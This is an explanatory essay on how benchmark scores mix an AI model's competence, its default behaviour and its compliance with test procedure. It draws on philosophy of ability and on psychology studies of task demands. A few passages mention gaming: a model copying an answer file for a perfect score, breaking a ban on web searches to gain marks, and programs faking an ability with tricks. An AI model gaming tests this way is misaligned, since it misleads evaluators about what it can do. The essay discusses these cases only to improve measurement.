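# Separating what an AI model can do, what it does by default and whether it follows the test procedure

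## What a benchmark score mixes together

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish it when they release a model, customers use it to choose between products, and people who study the dangers of AI rely on it to judge whether a model could help someone attack a computer network.

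A benchmark score depends partly on what the model can do, but also on what it tends to do without special instructions and on whether it follows the test's procedure and answer format. A model can lose marks for any of these reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### From prompt to mark

One item on an imaginary arithmetic test reads, "Pencils come in boxes of 12. A school needs 150 pencils. How many boxes must it buy?" The answer is 13, since 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils. Under the test's rules, the model must finish with a line containing the word "Answer", a colon and a numeral, and it must not search the web.

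A program called the harness joins the question to the instructions, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and sends the whole text to the model as a prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers, runs outside tools and tracks the progress of a task. The model then produces its output piece by piece until it finishes or hits a length limit. Finally, the scorer turns the output into a mark. A scorer can be a person, another language model or a few lines of code. Here it is code that looks for a numeral after "Answer:" and compares it with 13. The score is the average of the marks over all items.

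Laboratories use different terms. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a test item a task, each attempt at it a trial, the scorer a grader and the full record of an attempt a transcript. Its engineers run several trials of each task because a model's output changes from one run to the next.

Choices at any of these stages can change the score. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the same model can get anywhere from near zero to about 90% of questions right, depending on how the evaluator formats the questions, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and how long the answers may be. Such choices can even reverse the ranking of models. A score therefore measures a model together with a particular harness, prompt and scorer.

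### One question, missed in three ways

Suppose the model gets no mark for the pencils. One possibility is that it divides 150 by 12, gets 12.5, and answers 12, and goes on answering 12 however carefully anyone words the question and however much room it has to work. Then it lacks the competence. Competence here means what a model can do under some stated set of favourable conditions, whether or not it usually does it. The conditions have to be part of the claim, because a model with a calculator and ten attempts can do things that the same model cannot do in one attempt without tools. (Philosophers have their own accounts of what an ability is, and they disagree.)

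The model might instead ask whether the school has any pencils left from last year, and stop there. When told to work with the information it has, it correctly answers 13. It lost the mark because of its default behaviour, which is what a model does under ordinary prompts and settings, with no special effort to draw out its best performance.

The model might instead write that the school must buy thirteen boxes. That is correct, but the response has no "Answer:" line and no numeral, so the scorer has nothing to compare. This is a failure of protocol compliance, which means following the procedure, rules and answer format that a test specifies. Obeying the ban on web searches is also part of protocol compliance, though a model that broke the ban might well gain a mark.

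Compliance is worth measuring separately from competence because a model can have either one without the other. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model the same input twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an instruction to do something else. A model that returns the usual correct answer both times has shown that it can do the task but ignored the second instruction. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that compliance varies with the type of constraint, the number of constraints and their position in the prompt.

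Default behaviour is harder to identify because it affects more than whether the model makes an attempt. A model that immediately answers "12" to a casual question, but reaches the correct answer of 13 when told to work step by step, has also lost the mark through a habit. Habits can raise scores too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's blog post, describes a newer model that had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the newer model's apparent improvement disappeared. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a change of habit can look like a gain in competence.

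### A simple decomposition

If a test gives zero for every missing or unusable answer, its score splits into a product:

score = P(attempts the task) × P(usable answer, given an attempt) × P(correct, given both)

P stands for probability, which in practice is the share of items. The factors are the attempt rate, the usable rate and the accuracy on usable answers. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the factors depend on one another. It applies to any test on which a mark requires an attempt, a usable answer and a correct one.

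Now take three models that all score 60% on a test of 100 items.

| | Attempt rate | Usable rate | Accuracy on usable answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Three models can each score 60% on a 100-item test for different reasons. Model A answers every item in the proper form and gets 40 wrong. Model B also attempts every item, but the scorer can use only 75 of its answers, of which 60 are right. Model C declines to answer 25 items and gets 60 of the other 75 right. Someone who wants better results from Model B should look at its answer format or the program that reads the answers. For Model C, they should look at why it declines. Neither change would raise Model A's score, and if the prompt and settings were already as favourable as possible, its 60% is a fair measure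 of its competence on this test.

The factors do not match the three properties exactly. Declining a question usually reflects default behaviour, and an unusable answer usually reflects a failure of compliance, but whether an answer is usable also depends on the scorer. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study of how models pick out evidence, asked for answers in JSON, a strict data format. In its first episode, 22 of 30 outputs were valid JSON as they stood, seven had valid JSON inside other text, and one was broken but still showed which items the model had chosen. The scorer could use all 30, but a scorer that accepted only the first 22 would have put the usable rate at 73%. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) records format and readability as separate properties, since an answer can break the required format and still contain a value that a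 program can extract.

Evaluators also disagree about how to handle unreadable answers. *Task presentation and execution paths* keeps them in the denominator, and *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (2026) gives them zero, as the formula above does. *WORTH Benchmark* drops them, and excluded three of the 40 runs in its second episode. Two of those three were readable but cited evidence items that did not exist, so they could equally be counted as wrong answers.

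*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also leaves unreadable answers out of its accuracy figures, because a hand check of 500 responses found that the models, not the extraction program, caused the failures. That seems a better reason to count them as zero. The choice makes little difference in that study, where extraction failed for only 1.3% of the sample, but leaving out unreadable answers would raise Model B's score from 60% to 80%.

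Real usable rates can be as low as Model B's, or far lower. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted how often a simple pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in a model's output. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, the program failed on 8.1% of outputs on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 47.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The model's usable rate was therefore about 0.92 on the first test and about 0.53 on the second, though the program itself may have caused some of the failures.

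### Why accuracy on usable answers is still not competence

There are several reasons not to treat the last factor as the quantity of interest or say that Models B and C are "really" 80% models.

The items a model attempts are not a random sample of the test. Model C skipped 25 items. If those were the hardest ones and it would have failed them all, it would still score 60% after attempting every item. If a stray word in the question triggered the skips and the items were otherwise typical, it would score about 80%. If it would have answered every skipped item correctly, it would score 85%. The three factors don't narrow that range. Items with unusable answers may not be a random sample either. In the hand check for *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, 47% of the extraction failures were responses that gave several contradictory answers, and those probably came more often from questions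 that were difficult for the model.

A required format can also impair a model's reasoning, so that a compliance problem shows up as a wrong answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, for six models on three reasoning benchmarks. When the researchers only asked for the format, 55.7% of outputs were valid. When they used software to block any text that would break the format, 92.2% were valid. Accuracy still fell, from 61.5% in free form to 57.3% when the format was requested and 55.7% when it was enforced. These scores counted correct answers even if the formatting was broken, so the loss must have come from the answers themselves. The researchers ran these tests with the models' extended "thinking" switched off, and a model that reasons at length before formatting its answer may lose less accuracy.

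Even a model that attempts every item in the right format may perform below its best. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a very small addition to 18 language models, consisting of one set of numbers per layer that stayed the same for every question. Mean accuracy over 17 tasks rose from 0.620 to 0.746. They conclude that the models already had the capacity, since a fixed addition could hardly contain the answers. Part of the gain may have come only from better answering habits, but even then the earlier score underestimated the models' competence.

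A model can also get a perfect score by cheating. If it finds the answer file and copies from it, it attempts every item, keeps to the format and gets every answer right, so it scores 1 × 1 × 1 whether or not it can do arithmetic. The criteria for success can also be wrong. Anthropic mentions a run that failed the evaluation as written although the model had found a better solution for the user.

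### Earlier versions of the distinction

Linguists and psychologists met a similar problem when studying people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan because speakers have limited memory and get distracted. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker without these limits. Linguists therefore have to infer the system of rules a speaker has mastered from imperfect speech.

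In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the idea to machines, mostly to programs that classify images. He modeled his approach on research with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so the dropping may come from poor motor control. In other cases, the subject still fails after researchers work around such a constraint. Psychologists once thought chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught one sign language instead, and he learned some words but never the grammar.

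Firestone cites restricted answer options as a performance constraint on machines. An image classifier that called a pattern of noise a "crossword puzzle" could only output labels from a fixed list. When experimenters limited people to the same labels, the people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. For language models, van Duijn and colleagues add prompt format, context length and output limits as performance constraints.

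A distinction from personnel psychology comes closer to default behaviour. Lee Cronbach divided tests into those of maximum performance, which measure how well people do at their best, and those of typical performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes him as saying that tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does".

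In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared the maximum and typical performance of supermarket cashiers, in a study described in *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010). They used two samples, of 635 and 735 cashiers, from 12 supermarket chains. One sample was of new hires and the other of established staff. The researchers measured maximum performance with a job sample test and typical performance over four weeks of ordinary work at the till. The test was not a good guide to daily work. Although both measures were highly reliable, they did not correlate strongly. The correlations in the two samples were 0.14 and 0.32 for speed, and 0.11 and 0.17 for accuracy.

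A later meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), found a moderate correlation of 0.42 across studies, which means that each kind of performance explains less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The exact size of the correlation is uncertain. Klehe and Latham cite Sackett's own complaint, from 2007, that field studies rarely measure both kinds of performance in the same way and at the same time.

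Psychologists attribute the gap between what people can do and what they typically do mainly to motivation. We can explain the same gap in a language model without assuming that the model has motivation, since a different prompt or a longer output limit can be enough to produce it.

None of these precedents treats protocol compliance as a separate category. In Chomsky's scheme, a correct answer in the wrong format would be another flaw of performance. Firestone mentions that machines may misunderstand their task, but he treats this as an obstacle for the tester to remove. Sackett and his colleagues treat compliance as a precondition. In their model, as Klehe and Anderson describe it in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, maximum performance requires that people know they are being evaluated, that they accept the instruction to do their best, and that the task is short enough to hold their attention.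 In Klehe and Anderson's own experiment, 150 volunteers were asked to look up prices on retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Eight walked out, most of them because the task was too boring, and were excluded from the analysis. Excluding eight people out of 150 makes little difference to an average, whereas excluding the items that Model C declined would add twenty points to its score.

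## What it means to say that a model can do something

Whether an evaluator should drop the items that Model C declined depends on what the score is for. To measure how often the model will be useful, the evaluator should count them as failures. Measuring what the model can do first requires deciding what "can" means. Philosophers have argued about that since David Hume, mostly in debates about free will, and two recent accounts apply their work to AI. One is based on what happens when a model makes an attempt, and the other on how its success rate changes as tasks get harder.

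### Success when a model "tries"

On a natural first definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), suggest that most machine-learning researchers work with this idea. The conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing each piece of output. Harding and Sharadin treat the model itself as only the mathematical function that its trained parameters and architecture define. A poor prompt can therefore make a model fail at a task it is capable of doing.

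They object that this definition counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model outputs 57, which is the right sum, but it has probably not added anything. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, an older language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using three shortcuts, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance fell.

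Harding and Sharadin's solution adapts an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. On their account, a model can do a task only if there is some set of background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task.

"Aiming" here doesn't require a will or a mind, and an evaluator can check for it by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the edit matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when the edit is irrelevant to it, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34.

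An output can pass both checks and still be wrong. One model says a school needing 150 pencils must buy 12 boxes. If it says 14 boxes for 170 pencils, and still says 12 when someone rewords the original question, it is attempting the problem but getting it wrong. The model that asks whether the school has pencils left over gives the same reply for 150 and 170, so by this test it hasn't attempted the problem.

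In the full procedure, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and tests each output with a check chosen in advance. The evaluator throws away the outputs that don't count as attempts. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

A plain score doesn't distinguish how often a model attempts a task from how often it succeeds when it tries. Putting worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning raises its chance of success when it does. Training a model on human ratings to avoid harmful outputs mostly makes it attempt them less often, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the underlying capability in place.

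Discarding outputs can make a model look more capable than it is, though. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly however they are worded, and gives wrong guesses that change with the wording on the other 40. The second check rejects all 40 guesses, leaving a score of 60 out of 60. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, but this model tries on more than half. An evaluator who uses the procedure should at least report how many outputs the check removed and look at some of them.

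The check also doesn't suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. And a test of outputs can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all circumstances. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at the computation inside the model.

### Comparing two models fairly

HELM, a large framework for comparing language models, deliberately gave every model the same prompt and avoided what its designers called "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin think this confuses equal treatment with a fair comparison, because one prompt can hamper some models more than others.

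*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) makes the same point about people. In its example, Mary can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both would fail a test in silence, and only Mary would pass one at a heavy metal concert, so no single set of "normal conditions" is fair to both.

Harding and Sharadin would let each model be tested under whatever conditions suit it best. The requirement that the model must be trying rules out prompts that contain the answers. But the result then depends on how hard someone looked for the best conditions. A company that tries fifty prompts on its own model and two on a rival's will probably find that its own model does better. The evaluator should therefore put equal effort into the search for each model. For a customer who will use one fixed prompt,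 however, the right comparison is to test every model with that prompt.

### A curve in place of an average

The second account starts from physical properties such as fragility. A wine glass is fragile even when it is sitting safely on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities of AI systems are dispositions too, and that evaluators should measure them as engineers measure fragility, by varying the force and recording when the glass breaks. They write the quantity to be measured as

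p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behavior, such as giving the correct answer, π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ (theta) for the properties of the system. The evaluator keeps the system the same, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. The same formula describes a capability if the features in π make the task harder or easier, and a propensity if they are incentives, such as a user's moral justification for a harmful request or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

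Their example of a capability is arithmetic. The evaluator first decides what should make a sum hard, such as the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying, and then tests the model on sums that vary in each of these ways. In the following invented figures, only the number of steps varies.

| Steps in the sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
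| Model E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Models D and E would both score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of sum. But D gets 97% of sums with one to three steps right and only 5% of those with four or five, while E gets 70% and 45%. Their averages would therefore change with the mix of items. D is the better choice for someone who needs a model for short sums, but they couldn't tell that from the shared score of 60%.

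The evaluator has to define difficulty before testing and without reference to the model's results. Otherwise "hard" just means "often failed", and difficulty can't explain why the model failed. Voudouris and colleagues make this criticism of common uses of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers from the same table of right and wrong answers. Adding other systems to the table can therefore change a system's estimated ability.

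The main weakness of the account is that nobody has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that early thermometer makers also made progress with mistaken theories of heat. They also hope to use such curves to estimate abilities that are too dangerous to test directly, by measuring performance on harmless tasks with a similar structure. That seems riskier, because someone who had seen Model D only on sums of up to three steps would have had no reason to expect the collapse at four.

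### Inferring several abilities at once

Most tasks need more than one ability, so a failure can have several explanations. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with "measurement layouts". A layout is a diagram of how the demands of a task and the abilities of a system combine to produce success or failure, with an equation for each link.

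They first applied the method to 68 programs from a competition in which each program had to find a reward in a simulated arena. The 69 tasks varied in the size of the reward, its distance and its position. Leaving out random noise and a preference that some programs had for turning left or right, the layout was roughly

P(success) = f(navigation ability − navigation demand) × f(visual ability − visual demand)

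where f is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The two parts are multiplied because good navigation is no help to a program that can't see the reward. A statistical procedure then works backward from a program's successes and failures to the ability levels that would best account for them. It needs no comparison with other programs, and no separate test for each ability. For programs that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout predicted results on unseen tasks better than their average scores did.

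Nobody knew the true abilities of those programs, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. They split into two teams. One simulated the results of 30 imaginary programs on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The other had to work out from these results what each program could do, and described about 75% of the programs correctly. That team did well on programs that had object permanence but some other specific weakness.

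The method failed to detect the "fraudsters", programs that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also gave a wrong result for a program that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no entry for the type of task. A layout can attribute a failure only to causes that its designers thought of. Harding and Sharadin's check would help with the fraudsters, because the evaluator looks for items on which the trick and the real ability lead to different results. Burden and colleagues expect the method to work for language models too, but tested it only in these simulated arenas.

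### Masked abilities and models that cannot try

Philosophers have found two kinds of counterexample to defining what people can do as what they would do if they tried. In the first kind, something gets in the way of an ability that a person has. A good swimmer with a cramp can swim, even though she would fail if she tried now. Philosophers call an obstacle like the cramp a mask. *Agents' Abilities* explains why adding "if nothing interferes" to the definition doesn't help much (Jaster, 2020). The list of possible interferences is endless, and if the phrase covers anything that might prevent success, the definition becomes trivial, because anyone would succeed at anything if nothing prevented it.

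Harding and Sharadin largely avoid this problem by asking whether the model would succeed under some set of conditions, not necessarily the present ones. In their example, a filter blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its general capability but can't exercise it in any product that includes the filter. Voudouris and colleagues compare such a case to a glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as ever, but a test of the glass and box together measures something else. Under both accounts, the evaluator therefore has to say which system the claim is about. As a rule of thumb, Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same in every test as part of the model.

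In the second kind of counterexample, the person can't try. In a standard case, which Kittle discusses, a man has a pathological aversion to red candy. If he tried to take a piece, he would succeed, but he is unable to try, so it seems he can't take one. The equivalent for AI would be a model with such thorough safety training that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

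Harding and Sharadin reply that they could also require that a suitable action be available to the model, where an action is more available the more likely the model is to produce it. Jaster gives a similar answer for people. On her view, someone has an ability if there are relevant possible situations in which she intends to use it, and she succeeds in a large enough share of them. If we count a woman's coma as part of the situation, there are no situations in which she intends to juggle, so she can't juggle. Jaster allows that a comatose juggler can still juggle in another good sense. The same goes for the model, which lacks the ability under every prompt but might attempt the task again after a little further training.

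Kittle objects more fundamentally that trying to do something is simply acting, so asking whether someone can try repeats the original question. He adds that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to do anything. The first point is less damaging to an account that uses "trying" only as a label for a pattern in the outputs, because an evaluator can check for that pattern without knowing what the model is able to do. But it does bear on the extra condition about available actions, which brings back a kind of "can" and explains it by probability, so the account might as well start with the probability.

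Voudouris and colleagues do start there, and their account handles the asteroid example. But under their account, a low probability of success doesn't show whether the model tried and failed or never made an attempt. They also separate demands from incentives, but one change can affect both. For example, a longer sum is harder and may also make a model more likely to give a quick, careless answer. It makes sense to combine the accounts, and to record how many outputs were attempts and how many were correct at each level of difficulty.

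### How reliable, and with how much help

Neither account specifies how often a model must succeed before it counts as able. Some threshold is needed, because a program that picks words at random will produce a correct proof once in an enormous number of tries. Jaster thinks the threshold depends on context. We would not normally say that a darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a hundred throws can hit it, but in some contexts we might.

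The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. If "can do" means at least 90% success, Model D can do three-step sums and Model E can't do even one-step sums. At 50%, E can do four steps and D only three. For dangerous abilities a low threshold may be appropriate because an attacker can often try again, and even the poor darts player has about a 63% chance of at least one bull's-eye in a hundred throws. If evaluators report the success rate at each level of difficulty, readers can apply their own threshold.

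Whether a model counts as able to do something also depends on how much help it gets. Harding and Sharadin describe competence as something that stays the same while prompts and settings vary. But if success under any conditions counts, then so does success with a prompt that teaches the method step by step. Further training is a harder case. They regard a model after further training as a new model, yet they accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest that the computing power needed for such training could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. There is a separate dispute about when training creates an ability rather than revealing one.

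In one sense, a model's competence exists apart from any stated amount of prompting, tools and training. The model's parameters are the same however much of these the evaluator uses, and so is the whole relation between the help the model gets and its rate of success. But "it can" or "it can't" describes only one part of that relation, and has no definite meaning until someone says which part. Kittle reaches much the same conclusion about people. When a woman asks whether her frail father is able to walk to the car, her brother knows that she means a short distance on flat ground. Her intention determines what counts as being able to walk, not any general standard of normal walking.

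It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show ability, but failure under twenty prompts doesn't rule out success under another. To be supportable, a claim of inability must specify the system, the task and its difficulty, what counts as success, how often it must occur, and the budget. It must also include evidence that the model was trying. For example, an evaluator could show that "Without tools or further training, Model D solved fewer than 5% of five-step sums under each of 20 prompts, and at least 95% of its outputs were attempts." This is a much weaker claim than "Model D can't do five-step sums".

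### Where protocol compliance fits

Neither account treats protocol compliance as a separate category. Voudouris and colleagues list instruction-following among the incidental demands that change a score without reflecting the capability in question. Harding and Sharadin count the wording of the prompt among the background conditions, so an evaluator may replace a format that hinders the model. That is reasonable if the claim is about arithmetic, since writing "Answer:" before the result isn't part of adding numbers.

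For other claims, the format is part of the ability. If a company wants a model to fill in orders that another program will process, a correct order is still a failure if the program can't read it. Harding and Sharadin say that a test should resemble how people will use the model, so here the test should score the format too.

Compliance is also a disposition in its own right, and it varies with both demands and incentives. Purpura and colleagues found that compliance depends on the number of instructions, which affects how difficult it is to comply. A ban on web searches involves incentives, because obeying it doesn't affect a model's score on questions the model can answer without help but may lower its score on the others. The ban therefore tests whether the model still obeys when a search would improve its score. One could add compliance to a measurement layout as another ability, with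 the number of format rules as its demand.

It is generally best to measure compliance with the test procedure separately, and to count it as part of an ability only when the claim about that ability refers to the format or the rules.

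## Knowledge that a test's own demands can hide

A test can require more than the ability its designers want to measure. Besides following format rules, a test-taker may have to make sense of an odd question, keep several facts in mind, or judge something they normally just do. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands and have argued for decades about how many of young children's mistakes they cause.

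### A child's wrong answer

In the best-known case, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story like this one in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green one. The children were asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

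The youngest children may answer wrongly because they don't yet understand that someone can have a false belief, or because they misunderstand the question. A child who understands Maxi's mistake might, for instance, hear "Where will he look?" as "Where should he look?" Some children name the chocolate's real location while their eyes go to where Maxi would look. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* mentions misleading wording and limited processing as possible reasons.

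If a test's demands hide what children know, reducing those demands should help. Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, cite evidence that children of two and a half can answer false-belief questions when the demands are low enough. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children on a version in which they did not have to set aside their own knowledge of the truth, and the younger children passed as often as the older ones. But *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* found no difference between the standard test and an acted-out version. Some psychologists still think that children's understanding of belief really changes at around four.

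Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to explain how task demands differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, whereas turning the same sum into a story about pencils changes its demands.

### One grammar item, tested in two ways

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" to illustrate two ways of testing whether a model distinguishes good grammar from bad.

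One way is to ask the model which of two numbered sentences is better English and tell it to respond with 1 or 2. The researcher looks up the probability the model gives each digit as the next piece of text and counts the likelier digit as its answer. Since a model may favour whichever sentence comes first, the researcher asks again with the sentences swapped and averages the two results.

The other way involves no question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence:

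P(Every child has studied) = P(Every) × P(child | Every) × P(has | Every child) × P(studied | Every child has)

The vertical bar means "given". The researcher does the same for the sentence with "have" and counts the item as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 and "have" 0.001, and that "studied" then gets 0.002 either way. The first two factors are the same for both sentences, so the grammatical one is 40 times as probable. It doesn't matter that both sentences are very improbable. Because they differ in only one word, their length and the rarity of their other words hardly affect the comparison.

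The same model could do no better than chance when asked which of two numbered sentences is better. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.4 whichever sentence comes first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. The format of its answer can't be the reason, because the researcher compares only the probabilities of the two digits. The model must have failed at something else the question requires, such as interpreting it, comparing two quoted sentences or matching the better one to its number.

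Hu and Levy tried both methods on three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tests included 735 sentence pairs about grammar and 395 about plausibility, such as whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that showed both sentences together worked better than prompts that asked about one sentence at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a judgement prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar.

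Hu and Levy also suggested that sentence probabilities could represent a model's competence, in Chomsky's sense, and that its responses to prompts could represent its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this kind of distinction for language models. He argues that people can recover from a slip of grammar if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its mistakes directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples in the prompt, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's errors. This is a good reply, but it also weakens their own suggestion, because sentence probabilities are what the model produces under one set of conditions, and other conditions may suit it better.

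### Smaller models lose more

Hu and Frank studied whether task demands reduce performance more in weaker models, as they seem to in younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared judgement prompts with probabilities, and writing out an answer with choosing from a fixed list. They called the difference between the low-demand and high-demand results the demand gap.

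The gap shrank as model size increased on tests of grammar, word prediction and analogies between patterns of digits. The grammar result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia family of models mostly didn't fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, the low-demand method showed the ability earlier. None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so the judgement prompts were probably harder for them than for a chatbot of the same size.

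On a fourth test, of trick questions, the gap did not shrink significantly. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Small models gave slightly higher probability to the correct answers than to the tempting ones, but much higher probability to other, stranger answers. A choice between only two options therefore gave the models credit for answers they would rarely have written. Lowering a test's demands can make a model look more competent than it is.

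### Newer models sometimes do better when asked

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) repeated the comparison on 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Its 282 sentence pairs concerned which word is stressed. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

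Every model did better than chance by the probability method, and the small models did better by that method than when asked. Some of the larger models did better when asked. The best result, 95.3%, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose between the two sentences, well above that model's result from probabilities.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals without a reason in the conversation, so the style makes both sentences improbable and their probabilities harder to compare. To check this, he marked the stress with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. As he had predicted, accuracy fell more when measured by probabilities than when the model chose between two sentences. Choosing was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five.

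Reading probabilities therefore makes its own demand on the model. The probability of a sentence depends partly on what the model tends to write by default, so it can be a poor guide to what the model knows about sentences it would seldom write. The problem may extend beyond stress. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", and judgement prompts generally did better there too. Pasternak compares the two methods to testing production and comprehension in people, and recommends using both.

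### A better score for the wrong reason

Kouwenhoven and his colleagues applied the probability method to false beliefs. They gave 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 192 versions of stories like Maxi's. The main character misses the move in half of the versions, and so has a false belief, but sees it and has a true belief in the rest. The last sentence began either "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two places as the next word.

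In the false-belief stories, models did better with "thinks" than with "goes to get". That result alone isn't enough to conclude that "goes to get" imposes a demand that hides the models' understanding. The true-belief stories don't fit that conclusion, as these results for the OLMo 2 models after their initial training show.

| OLMo 2 model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
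|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gets 94% of false-belief stories right but only 19% of true-belief ones. Changing "goes to get" to "thinks" lowers its average accuracy across both kinds of story from 72% to 56%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may push a model toward the place where the object isn't, because people tend to say that Alex "thinks" something when he may be wrong and that he "knows" it otherwise.

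A higher score after a change of wording does not by itself show that the old wording hid an ability. The evaluator also needs matching items on which bias alone would give the wrong answer.

### Doubting failure as well as success

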